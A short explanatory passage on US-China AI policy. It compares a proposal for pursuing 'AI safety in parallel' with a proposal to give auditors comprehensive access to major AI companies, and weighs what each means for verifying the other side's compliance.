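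Neither document requires anyone to count chips, declare training runs or admit foreign inspectors, and neither binds the United States and China to each other. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Two months later, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic course. If each country worked on safety separately, neither would have to open its data centers, but each would have to judge the other's progress from published information and its own intelligence.

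AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and proposes that both countries give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies instead of waiting for new monitoring technology. This would greatly improve the chance of catching a violation inside those companies. But it would also expose nearly everything that managed access is designed to protect, and the auditors would still not know about an undeclared military data center.
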